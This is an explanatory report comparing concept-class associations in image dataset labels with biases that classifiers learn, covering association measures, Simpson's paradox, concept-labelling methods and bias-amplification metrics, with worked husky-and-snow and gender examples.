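# Dataset bias and model-learned bias: comparing concept associations in labels and in internal representations

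## What it means for a bias to be in the data or in the model

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Almost all modern classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have already sorted, and these examples often contain unintended patterns. If many pictures of one animal happen to show snow, a classifier trained on them may treat snow as a sign of that animal. Researchers use the word "bias" both for the pattern in the examples and for what the classifier learns from it, and the two can differ.

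Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 photographs of huskies and 1,000 of wolves, with snow in 300 of the husky photographs (30%) and 100 of the wolf photographs (10%). These invented counts give a gap of 20 percentage points. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) used the opposite association. To train a deliberately bad classifier, they hand-picked 20 images in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Only 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue, and 10 trusted the classifier. After the students saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction, 25 mentioned snow and 3 still trusted the classifier.

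### Classes, concepts and what happens inside a network

Husky and wolf are the classes, the categories the classifier chooses between. Each photograph has a label that gives its class, and the classifier trains on both. Snow is a concept, meaning a property that a person can name and that a picture may or may not have. The class labels don't show which photographs contain snow, so somebody has to record that separately, by hand or with another program. The classifier usually doesn't receive those records, so any link it forms between snow and huskies comes from the pixels.

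The classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network takes in a picture as a list of its pixels' brightness values and passes the list through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule to each sum (a common one turns negative values into zero) and passes the results on. An activation is the number that one unit of a layer produces for one picture. A layer's activations together make up its representation of the picture, so a layer with 512 units represents each picture as 512 numbers.

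The last layer gives a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the predictions agree better with the labels. This procedure treats fur and snow the same way, so if snow helps to lower the error, the weights can come to reflect it.

### Dataset bias as an association, and two other uses of the term

*Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues, 2025) defines dataset bias as a disproportionate link between certain concepts and particular classes, and illustrates it with snow and huskies. Such a link is an association, meaning a statistical dependence. Snow appears in 20% of the 2,000 photographs, but in 30% of those that show a husky. Several formulas measure the strength of the link, and none of them implies that one thing causes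 the other or that anyone is harmed.

The label association is the part of a dataset's bias that shows up in its labels, and it may not be all of the bias. For example, the husky photographs may also have been taken from a lower angle, and a network can learn that difference even though nobody recorded it.

Computer vision researchers often use "dataset bias" in a different sense, to mean that whole collections of images differ from one another. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of 12 well-known collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they cropped images from five collections to show only cars, it still scored 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Because of these differences, average precision at finding pictures with cars fell from 53.4% to 27.5% when the test images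 came from a different collection than the training images.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three far larger web collections and reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced that accuracy largely to image resolution, which leaves marks that survive resizing, so much of it may have little to do with what the pictures show. When they grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections barely better than chance. In any case, a program can tell two collections apart even if, within each, snow is as common in pictures of huskies as in pictures of wolves.

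In the other rival sense, which is social, a dataset is biased if it is unfair to some group of people. Liu and He distinguish this from their own topic using the example of an indoor furniture dataset, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. A concept-class association can lead to unfairness. In CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity faces, blond hair is associated with the label "not male", and Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention IoU* that a network trained to detect blond hair may then use gendered features of the face as well as the hair. Whether that is unfair to anyone depends on what people do with the output, so it can't be determined by counting labels.

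### Legitimate and spurious associations

A classifier ought to use some associations. Nearly every photograph of a zebra shows stripes, and stripes are part of what a zebra looks like. Snow is associated with huskies in photographs but is not part of what a husky looks like. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal but arises by coincidence or because a third factor influences both variables. For the huskies, the third factor might be where their owners live and take photographs. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024), a survey of the subject, defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class even though the two are correlated in the data.

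These definitions are harder to apply than they look. Zebras do live on savannahs, so it is unclear whether a savannah background is a spurious cue for them. It would work well enough on a wildlife camera in Kenya but fail at a zoo. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives a similar example. Tidal range and night-time brightness both follow the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other, yet a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well.

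Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used causation to define them. Far more defined them by whether the correlation would hold on new data (126 papers) or was relevant to the task (104). Others used whether it was harmful (80) or whether a human would use it (53), and some papers used several of these tests. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia detector that had picked up on a metal token, which technicians place at the edge of chest X-rays in slightly different positions at different hospitals. That detector can be objected to on all four grounds, but the tests give different results for the savannah. An association table can show how strong a link is, but whether the link is spurious also depends on what the classifier is for.

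### Three ways for a model to have the bias

"The model has learned that huskies go with snow" can mean three different things.

A bias in the model can mean that the association appears in the predictions, for example when the pictures the network classifies as huskies contain snow more often than those it classifies as wolves. It can also mean that the association is encoded, so that someone can read it from the activations. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of one layer to predict whether the picture shows snow. Or it can mean that the network uses the association, so that changing the snow in the picture or in the activations changes the output.

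Four invented networks show how these can differ. Each classifies a new set of 2,000 photographs with the same counts as before. Networks A and B classify every photograph correctly using only the shape of the head. A's last layer before the scores retains no information about the background, while B's retains some information about the snow that has no effect on the scores. Network C mislabels 50 wolves as "husky" because of a dusting of snow, and 50 huskies as "wolf" because of deep snow that hides their legs. Network D labels every photograph with snow "husky" and classifies the rest correctly.

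| Network | Snow among pictures called husky | Snow among pictures called wolf | Can a probe tell snowy from snowless pictures of the same animal? | Answers that change when someone edits the snow out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | No | 0 |
| B | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 300 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 | Yes | 100 |
| D | 400 of 1,100 | 0 of 900 | Yes | 100 |

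Networks A, B and C all show the same 20-point gap in their predictions between pictures with and without snow. A and B don't rely on snow, and they show the gap because they classify the animals correctly. C makes 100 mistakes because of snow, but the mistakes cancel out in the totals. The probe column uses pictures of the same animal because, even in network A, a probe could rate snow as more likely for huskies than for wolves. This could happen because the layer separates the two animals and snow is more common among huskies.

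Real networks show the same gaps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a probe as evidence that a property is encoded but not that the model uses it, since a layer can retain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. For *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and keeps a separate list of activations for each, to count simple shapes. In the final layers, probes could recover the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet transplanting those activations from one picture's run into another's did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the transplants did change the answer. This was one small network on artificial images, so it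 shows that what a probe can recover may differ from what a network uses, but not how often this happens.

*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) gives an example of the third sense with actual huskies. Pasting a person into sixty pictures lowered a network's average score for "Siberian husky" from 0.377 to 0.265. Pasting in a blank patch instead lowered it only to 0.342, so covering up part of the picture explains less than a third of the drop.

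Research on language models captures part of this distinction by calling bias in a model's representations intrinsic and bias in its outputs extrinsic. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) cites findings that measuring intrinsic bias is not enough to tell how bias will appear in outputs. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests how far intrinsic bias carries over into outputs by comparing bias in the representations of models that link images and text with bias in their search results.

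### Reproduction, amplification and attenuation

A model reproduces an association in the data if its own association is equally strong, amplifies it if its own is stronger, and attenuates it if its own is weaker. Both must be measured on the same scale. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of English learners' work, uses a simple version of this comparison, subtracting the gap between two groups in the labelled data from the gap in the model's predictions. For snow, the difference is zero for networks A, B and C. Network D has a gap of about 36 points, compared with 20 in the data, so it amplifies the association by about 16 points.

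The size of the amplification depends on the scale used. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a paper on image generators, measures the share of examples that fit the stereotype. Here those are the huskies with snow and the wolves without it, which make up 60% of the photographs. Replacing the true classes with network D's answers raises the share to 65%, an amplification of 5 percentage points.

Random errors can attenuate an association even when training has filtered nothing out. A network that misclassified one picture in ten in each class, regardless of snow, would label 1,000 pictures husky, 280 of them snowy, and 1,000 wolf, 120 of them snowy. These errors alone would shrink the gap from 20 percentage points to 16.

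### Why the location of the bias matters

People who find a biased classifier can change the data or how the model learns. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, says that arguments over which of the two is to blame are often acrimonious, with the parties talking past each other. It accepts that bias can enter during data gathering, algorithm design and model building.

In the running example, the remedy on the data side is to add about 286 photographs of wolves in snow, so that 30% of the wolf photographs show snow, as with the huskies. Snow alone then doesn't help a network trained on the new set tell huskies from wolves, so this is sensible to try for network D but would be wasted effort for network A. Saleknia and Sabokrou list more refined methods for changing either the data or the model. Some reweight the training examples or drop the ones that are easiest to predict.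 Others keep the examples unchanged and train the network so that its inner layers lose information about, say, gender.

Balanced data may be impossible to get, and sometimes the data are only part of the problem. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports on image generators trained on CelebA, where 58.32% of the faces are labeled "female" and 41.68% "male". A shallow generator produced roughly those proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated the imbalance. These are base rates rather than concept-class associations, but the generators had the same training data, so the difference between them must come from the model. The deeper models still amplified an imbalance that was already in the data, so balancing the data would also be a remedy.

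Knowing the direction of an error also helps in correcting it. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) argues that a captioning program that writes "woman" because it has detected a knife needs a different correction from one that writes "knife" because it has detected a woman.

A known weakness in a network's predictions can have several causes inside the network. Serianni and colleagues describe a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds that does badly on landbirds photographed over water. The classifier may be relying on the water, or on boats that appear in water scenes. Or it may be using only the bird's appearance and failing because landbirds over water are usually in flight, and so look small and unfamiliar. Masking the background would help in the first two cases, but the third requires more pictures of landbirds in flight.

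## Measuring concept-class associations in the labels

To compare a model with its training data, researchers first measure the concept-class association in the data by counting labels. The counts for huskies, wolves and snow fit in a small grid called a contingency table.

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wolf | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

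An association table summarises many such grids, with one row per class and one column per concept. Each cell holds one number calculated from the four counts in the grid for that class and concept. If the dataset has more than two classes, the "wolf" row of the grid becomes "every other class".

### Seven ways to turn four counts into one number

The conditional probability of snow given husky, P(snow | husky), is 300/1,000 = 0.30. It depends only on the husky photographs, so it would still be 0.30 if every wolf stood in snow. The order of the terms also matters, because P(husky | snow), the share of snowy photographs that show a husky, is 300/400 = 0.75.

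The difference between classes is 20 percentage points, or 0.20. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a huge collection of captioned web images, measures gender bias this way. It takes the share of captions that contain a given word among images of people who appear female and subtracts the share among images of people who appear male.

Lift is the number of photographs in which a class and a concept occur together, divided by the number expected if the two were independent. Huskies make up 50% of the photographs and 20% of all photographs show snow, so under independence 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% would show a husky in snow. The actual share is 15%, so the lift is 1.5. For wolves and snow, the lift is 0.5. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural logarithm of lift, so it is ln 1.5 = 0.41 for huskies and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for wolves. A PMI of zero means no association.

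Normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) divides PMI by −ln P(husky, snow). P(husky, snow) is the 15% just mentioned, and −ln 0.15 is 1.90, so the nPMI is about 0.21. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a pair scores 1 only if neither concept ever appears without the other. Even if no wolf appeared in snow, huskies and snow would score only 0.37, because 700 huskies would still appear without snow.

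The odds ratio is the odds of snow for huskies (300 to 700) divided by the odds for wolves (100 to 900), which gives 3.86. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which here is (300 × 900 − 700 × 100) / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 400 × 1,600) = 0.25.

### What happens when the concept is rarer

The measures change differently depending on how snow becomes rarer. In the middle column of figures below, snow is ten times rarer in both classes, with 30 snowy photographs among 1,000 huskies and 10 among 1,000 wolves. The last column shows the effect of deleting nine in ten of the original snowy photographs and keeping all the others, which leaves 730 huskies and 910 wolves.

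| Measure | Original counts | Snow ten times rarer in each class | Nine in ten snowy photographs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(snow \| husky) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Difference between classes | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Lift | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| PMI | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| nPMI | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Odds ratio | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.86 |
| Phi | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Lift and PMI don't change when the rate of snow falls by the same factor in every class, and the odds ratio doesn't change when the dataset includes a larger or smaller share of the snowy photographs. The other four measures fall sharply when snow becomes rarer in either way, so they will usually make a rare concept look weakly associated with every class.

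Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004), in *Introduction to Data Mining*, illustrate the case for the odds ratio with an example from the statistician Frederick Mosteller. Gender and high grades are associated in a sample of 3 male and 7 female students. A second sample has twice as many men and ten times as many women, with the same proportion of high grades within each gender, so the underlying association should be the same. The odds ratio is 2.67 in both samples, but phi drops from 0.22 to 0.13. This invariance matters for image datasets because their compilers often decide how many pictures each class gets.

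Lift has a different weakness in that it tends to be higher for rare items. Tan and colleagues compare two items that each appear in 10 of 100 records with two that each appear in 90 of 100. The items in each pair always appear together, but the lift is 10 for the rare pair and 1.11 for the common one. Lift also can't exceed one divided by the class's share of the dataset. That maximum is 2 for huskies but would be 1,000 in a dataset with a thousand equal classes, so comparing lifts between datasets is risky.

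Data mining has long faced these problems in its search for patterns such as "shoppers who buy bread also buy butter". *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis* warns that common measures may give conflicting information about the same pattern. *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) found that conditional probability favours common items and that rankings by lift are very unstable. Slightly changing the minimum count required for a pattern can put quite different patterns at the top.

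### How the choice of measure changed a gender ranking

In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021), Aka, Burke and colleagues examined which labels lean most towards "man" or "woman" in Open Images, a collection of photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels. For each label, such as "bike", they subtracted its association with "man" from its association with "woman", then ranked the labels by the difference. They repeated the ranking with ten measures of association.

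PMI, a squared variant of PMI and a log-likelihood ratio had the same top 100 labels. The difference in conditional probability and two measures of overlap, the Jaccard index and the Sørensen-Dice coefficient, shared about 70 of their top 100. But squared PMI and Sørensen-Dice shared only 7.

The metrics' rankings differ mostly because of base rates, or how often each label appears. The top 100 labels by difference in conditional probability appeared on between 6,104 and 785,045 images, and those most associated with "woman" included "Happiness" and "Fashion". The top 100 by PMI appeared on between 15 and 10,551 images and included "Treggings" and "Boho-chic". The top 100 by nPMI appeared on between 34 and 270,748 images, and "Long Hair" (56,832 images) ranked near "Dido Flip" (140).

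The difference between a label's PMI with "woman" and its PMI with "man" favours rare labels, though in theory it shouldn't. The label's base rate cancels out in the subtraction, which for the label "bike" leaves ln [P(bike | woman) / P(bike | man)]. But as Aka and colleagues explain, a rare label may appear with one of the genders in only a single image, which makes the ratio very large.

They recommended nPMI because it brings up common and rare labels in one list. They considered it cruder to sort labels into frequency bands and choose a threshold for each band. That is a good reason to use nPMI for auditing a large set of labels, but it doesn't show that the nPMI ranking is correct, since nobody knows the true order. The ranking is also still noisy, and its top 100 included a label that appeared with "man" on only one image.

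An automatic classifier produced the labels, so the rankings describe a model's output, although the same formulas work on labels from people. The nPMI formula in the paper's appendix lacks the usual minus sign, so copying it reverses the direction of every gap.

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates nPMI for every pair among the 80 object categories in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using 117,266 images. Toasters and microwaves score high, while toasters and cars score low. Toasters and giraffes never appear together, so their score would require the logarithm of zero. The paper treats it as undefined, although nPMI approaches −1 as the joint probability approaches zero. A pair must also share at least five images to count as typical, so a single image cannot make a pair typical. The researchers used the scores to select test images, and models of five kinds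 were 5 to 11 percentage points worse at recognising objects in atypical pairs.

### A confidence interval for one cell

If the 2,000 photographs are a random sample from a larger collection, the standard error of the 20-point difference is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000 + 0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.017, or 1.7 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from 16.6 to 23.4 points.

The interval for the odds ratio is calculated using logarithms. The standard error of ln 3.86 is √(1/300 + 1/700 + 1/100 + 1/900) = 0.126, and converting back gives an interval from 3.0 to 4.9. Suppose instead that only 3 huskies and 1 wolf stood in snow. The lift would still be 1.5 and the odds ratio would be 3.0, but the odds ratio's interval would run from about 0.3 to 29. (This approximation is poor for such small counts, but a better one would also give a very wide interval.) Readers couldn't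 distinguish the two cases from an association table that reports only the lift.

Another method is the bootstrap, which doesn't need a separate formula for each measure. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that are unusually common among the images a model ranks highest for a search term. They resampled their data with replacement 1,000 times, recalculated the difference each time, and reported a concept only if the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

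If someone has checked every photograph in the training set for snow, and the question is only what that set contains, the gap is exactly 20 points and needs no interval. Sampling error matters when only some of the photographs have snow labels, or when the claim is about the wider source they came from. For claims about the wider source, these intervals may also be too narrow, because ten shots of one dog on one afternoon are not independent.

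### Marginal and conditional associations

The 20-point gap is a marginal association, meaning that it ignores everything except the animal and the snow. A conditional association holds some third variable fixed. The two can have opposite signs, as they do if the same photographs divide up by season like this:

| | Huskies | Huskies with snow | Wolves | Wolves with snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 500 | 290 (58%) | 100 | 64 (64%) |
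| Rest of the year | 500 | 10 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| Whole year | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |

Snow is more common in photographs of wolves than of huskies, by 6 percentage points in winter and 2 points in the rest of the year. Over the whole year, however, it is 20 points more common with huskies. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because half of the husky photographs date from winter but only a tenth of the wolf photographs do. If both animals had the dataset's overall mix of seasons (30% winter), snow would appear in 18.8% of husky photographs and 22.0% of wolf photographs, a gap of 3.2 points towards wolves.

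Both figures are correct, but they measure different associations. The marginal association is useful to a network that can detect snow but has no other clue to the season, because 75% of snowy photographs show huskies. If the network can also recognise winter from bare trees or low light, snow adds little information, and what it adds favours wolves. The seasonal figures suggest that collecting more winter photographs of wolves would help fix the dataset.

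An analyst can't condition on every variable. Each added variable splits the counts further, and there are already only 100 winter wolves. The analyst also has to know about a variable and have a record of it, and web photographs often have no reliable date. Published association tables are therefore nearly always marginal, or conditional on one or two variables that somebody happened to record.

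### Where the concept labels come from

The most direct way to find out which photographs contain snow is to ask people, but this becomes impractical with many concepts. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 9.2 million images with 19,794 possible labels. Classifiers proposed likely labels for each image, and up to seven people voted to confirm or reject each proposed label.

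A label can therefore mark an object as present or absent, or be unknown because nobody checked. Unknown labels are common. Two experts searched 100 of the images for objects from 600 categories and found that the existing labels covered only 43% of the objects there, or 59% excluding very small and mostly hidden ones. The corresponding estimate for COCO is 83%.

Counting unknown as absent can distort these measures. If only 43% of the snowy photographs in each class were labeled as snowy, the table would show 129 snowy huskies and 43 snowy wolves. The difference would shrink from 20 points to 8.6 and the odds ratio would fall from 3.86 to 3.30, while the lift would remain 1.5. The distortion is worse if the classifier that proposes the labels suggests snow more readily for huskies. If 60% of the snowy huskies and 30% of the snowy wolves were labeled as snowy, the odds ratio would rise to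 7.1 for the same photographs. Aka and colleagues warn about this kind of omission.

Using only the photographs that somebody has checked doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier helped choose which ones to check. A safer method is to draw a random sample from each class and check every photograph in it for snow. With 200 huskies and 200 wolves, the interval around a 20-point difference would extend about 8 points either way. This sample is large enough to show that an association exists, but not to detect a small change in it.

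Models can also label the images. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) gave every image to a model that takes both pictures and text, with a fixed instruction to list the objects and the gender of each face. The instruction omitted the search term that had produced the image, so that the term couldn't influence the answer. Parent and colleagues used a program to caption each image, extracted the things each caption mentioned, and merged synonyms such as "tv" and "television". They show that random caption errors shrink a difference between two groups of images without changing its sign, provided that the captioner does better than chance. Their proof assumes the same error rates in both groups, which may not hold if the captioner wrongly reports snow more often when the image shows a husky.

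Researchers often use CLIP for zero-shot labelling, which means labelling a concept without any training examples of it. CLIP has learned from captioned images to convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that are similar when the picture and sentence match. To label snow, a researcher compares each photograph with a phrase such as "a photo of snow" and labels it snowy if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of photographs labelled snowy, which by itself changes most measures of association.

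CLIP also has its own associations. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) cut 100 albatrosses out of their photographs and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. The average similarity to the word "albatross" was 0.281 over the ocean and 0.252 over the forest. A threshold of 0.27 would accept an image with the average ocean score and reject one with the average forest score. An association table built from such labels would partly reflect CLIP's associations.

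### ConceptScope: finding the concepts automatically

All of these methods except captioning require a list of concepts to look for. Choi and Lim avoid needing one by using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations in a form easier to interpret. They start from CLIP, which divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each as 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converts those into 32,768 numbers, called latents, and then reconstructs the original 1,024 from them. Training penalises reconstruction errors and large latents, which pushes most latents to zero. Ideally, each remaining latent corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a beach or a dotted pattern.

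The autoencoder was trained on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes. Discarding the latents that never became strongly active or were active almost everywhere left 3,103. GPT-4o gave each remaining latent a short name based on the five images that activated that latent most, at a total cost of about $7. The names are only for human readers and don't affect the measurements.

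The next step is to separate concepts that belong to a class from those that merely accompany it. For each class, Choi and Lim take the 20 strongest concepts and a random 128 images, and measure how well an image matches the class name according to CLIP. They do this for the whole image, for the image with the concept's region blanked out, and for that region alone. Two scores follow, both averaged over the images:

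- Necessity is the match for the whole image divided by the match without the concept.
- Sufficiency is the match for the concept alone divided by the match for the whole image.

For one picture of a freight car, the match was 0.25 for the whole image, 0.20 with the train blanked out and 0.27 with only the train left. That gives a necessity of 1.25 and a sufficiency of 1.08, and their mean, about 1.17, is the alignment score. Concepts whose alignment score exceeds a threshold for the class are target concepts, and the others are context. Railroad tracks and graffiti counted as context for freight cars because blanking them out barely changed the match.

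A concept's strength in a class is its average activation over all images of the class. A context concept is a bias concept if its strength is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts. Classes had 2.45 bias concepts on average. For example, necklaces were associated with mannequins, and gymnastics competitions with balance beams. About 75% of the images of leatherback sea turtles were taken on beaches, and only 15% underwater.

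Choi and Lim checked the latents against human labels for objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions in six existing datasets. The latents' average F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases found, was 0.72. They scored lower on textures (0.57) and emotions (0.55) than on objects (0.83). Captions from two other models had F1 scores of 0.58 and 0.43, mainly because they missed specifics, for example by describing blond hair as "light-colored". The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.76 for the latents.

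In a second test, Choi and Lim used datasets with known biases. For each dataset, they retrieved the ten test images with the highest activation for the bias concept and counted how many contained it. All ten did on both CelebA and Waterbirds, where 95% of the waterbirds in the training set have water behind them. Two earlier methods also scored 100% on both datasets, so these datasets are too easy to separate the methods. On NICO++, which pairs six classes with six kinds of background, ConceptScope scored 73–74% and the best earlier method 60–67%. These tests show that the latents can be used to find images with a given background, but not that concept strength accurately measures how common the background is.

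CLIP both supplies the concepts and determines which ones belong to the class, so its biases could affect both steps. In the albatross test, "ocean" was still classified as context, with alignment scores of 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 1.05 and 1.15 for "seabird". Three versions of CLIP trained on different data produced very similar classifications (a kappa of 0.875, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring, although all three could share a bias common in web images.

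A more basic difficulty is that concept strength is an average within one class. If snow appeared with 30% of huskies and 30% of wolves, the difference between classes would be zero and the lift would be 1, but snow could still be a bias concept for both. Concept strength is similar to P(snow | husky) in this way, except that it also depends on how much of the picture the snow fills. Dividing a concept's strength in one class by its average strength over the whole dataset would give a measure closer to lift.

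## Measuring and explaining amplification in predictions

To measure amplification, researchers run the model on new images from the same source as its training data and calculate the association from the same counts, using the model's predictions in place of the labels. They then subtract the association in the data. The result is negative when the model weakens the association. Most of this research is about gender, as annotators perceive it, in the image datasets COCO, which has object labels, and imSitu, which has labels for activities such as cooking. The papers call gender the attribute (A) and the object or activity the task (T), which correspond to a concept and a class in this report.

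### The original metric and its faults

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first metric of this kind. Their models predicted both the person's gender and the activity or objects in the image. For each activity, the bias score is one gender's share of the images:

b(cooking, woman) = images of women cooking / images of women or men cooking

This score was 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the predictions, an amplification of 0.18. For a whole model, the metric takes every pairing of a gender and an activity with a training score above 0.5, subtracts the training score from the predicted one, adds up the differences, and divides by the number of activities. The mean amplification over 212 imSitu activities was 0.050, and 0.072 for those with a training score above 0.7. Men made up 87.8% of the people shown "tuning" something in the training images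 and 100% in the predictions.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and found three faults in the metric.

The metric ignores base rates. It treats ovens as associated with men because men make up more than half (56%) of the people pictured with them. But men appear in 71.2% of all the images, so ovens are associated with women. Men appear with an oven in 1.03% of images, compared with 1.29% under independence, a lift of 0.80. The model strengthened the association with women by lowering men's share of the predicted ovens by 10 percentage points, but the amplification score was −0.10.

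The metric also tracks only positive associations, so it can score equally large changes differently. Suppose an activity appears in 40 of 50 images of one group and 10 of 50 images of another. One model never predicts the activity for the second group, and another always predicts it for the first. Each makes ten errors in the direction of the existing bias, but the first model scores 40/40 − 40/50 = 0.2 and the second scores 50/60 − 40/50 = 0.033.

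Finally, the metric mixes two kinds of error. Men's share of images with keyboards rose from 0.70 in the labels to 0.83 in the predictions. It could have risen because the model predicted keyboards when a man was present, or because it predicted men when a keyboard was present. In images of men, the model predicted keyboards too rarely (0.20% of the time, compared with a true rate of 0.32%). In images with keyboards, it predicted men too often (78%, compared with a true rate of 70%). The error came from predicting gender, so improving the keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

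Wang and Russakovsky also noticed that the model predicted "man" for 75.6% of images, while the true share was 71.2%. When they changed the prediction threshold to match the true share, overall amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' remedy, which adjusts predictions across the whole test set until the gender ratio for each object is close to the training ratio, reduced amplification only to 0.021. Nearly all of the measured amplification on COCO thus came from predicting too many men overall, not from stereotypes about particular objects.

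### Measuring each direction separately

Wang and Russakovsky's replacement is called directional bias amplification:

BiasAmp = 1/(|A||T|) × Σ [ yΔ + (1 − y)(−Δ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of an attribute a and a task t, and |A||T| is the number of pairs. The value of y is 1 if the pair occurs in the training data more often than under independence, P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. Strengthening a negative association therefore raises the score too. The change Δ has two versions:

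- A→T, for the attribute's effect on the predicted task: Δ = P(predicted t | a) − P(t | a)
- T→A, for the task's effect on the predicted attribute: Δ = P(predicted a | t) − P(a | t)

The husky classifiers don't predict snow, so only A→T applies to them. Huskies make up 75% of the 400 snowy photographs, and network D classifies all 400 as huskies, which raises the proportion by 0.25. It makes no mistakes on photographs without snow, so its score is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Network C's mistakes cancel out and give it a score of zero, so a zero score doesn't show that a network doesn't use the concept.

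Wang and Russakovsky tested the metric by hiding the people in COCO images and training networks to predict both objects and gender. They averaged the results over five training runs.

| People in the images | Original metric | A→T | T→A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Partly hidden | 0.014 | −0.004 | 0.043 |
| Fully hidden | 0.019 | −0.005 | 0.049 |

The directional scores show that hiding people reduced the effect of gender on the predicted objects, but the network then had to predict gender from the objects. The original metric is therefore misleading when it shows that hiding people makes amplification worse. The difference between partly and fully hiding people is within the variation between training runs. Scores in the two columns on the right can be compared only within a column.

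A model that doesn't predict gender has no T→A amplification. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few applications need to predict it, and that a captioning program could often write "person" instead.

### Why choosing the likeliest label amplifies

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate amplification with a dataset of 80 images. It has 30 women painting, 10 women not painting, 10 men painting and 30 men not painting, so 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. Suppose the person's gender is the only information in the images that helps predict painting. The most accurate classifier then predicts "painting" for every woman and for no man. The painting rate rises from 0.75 in the labels to 1 in the predictions for women and falls from 0.25 to 0 for men, so the A→T amplification is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25.

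The same classifier could instead output a probability of painting, 0.75 for each woman and 0.25 for each man. These probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match the actual frequencies, so their averages equal the rates in the data and the amplification is zero. The model has learned the same thing in both cases, so the amplification comes entirely from turning probabilities into labels.

More generally, suppose a model can't tell the images in a set apart, and a share p of them belong to the class. If the model chooses the likelier label, it puts all of them in the class when p is above one half and none when p is below. The predicted rate is then higher than the true rate by 1 − p or lower by p. A gender's overall rate is an average over such sets, weighted by their size, so its overall change is the weighted average of the changes in each set. These changes are small if the class is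 clear from the images, because p is then close to 0 or 1 in every set. They are largest when p is close to one half.

However, choosing the more likely label doesn't always amplify an association. If 40% of women and 20% of men were painting, the classifier would never predict painting, and the association would disappear. The directional score would be (−0.4 + 0.2)/2 = −0.1. Keyboards are rare in images of either gender, which may be why the COCO model predicted too few of them.

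Averaging probabilities also has a condition. They must be calibrated for each gender separately. If the images contained no useful information, a model could give everyone a probability of 0.5. That would be calibrated for the 80 images as a whole, but it would erase the difference between women and men.

Another way to avoid amplification is to draw each label at random according to its probability, but this lowers accuracy. In the painting example, the more likely label is right for 60 of the 80 images (75%), while random draws would be right 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

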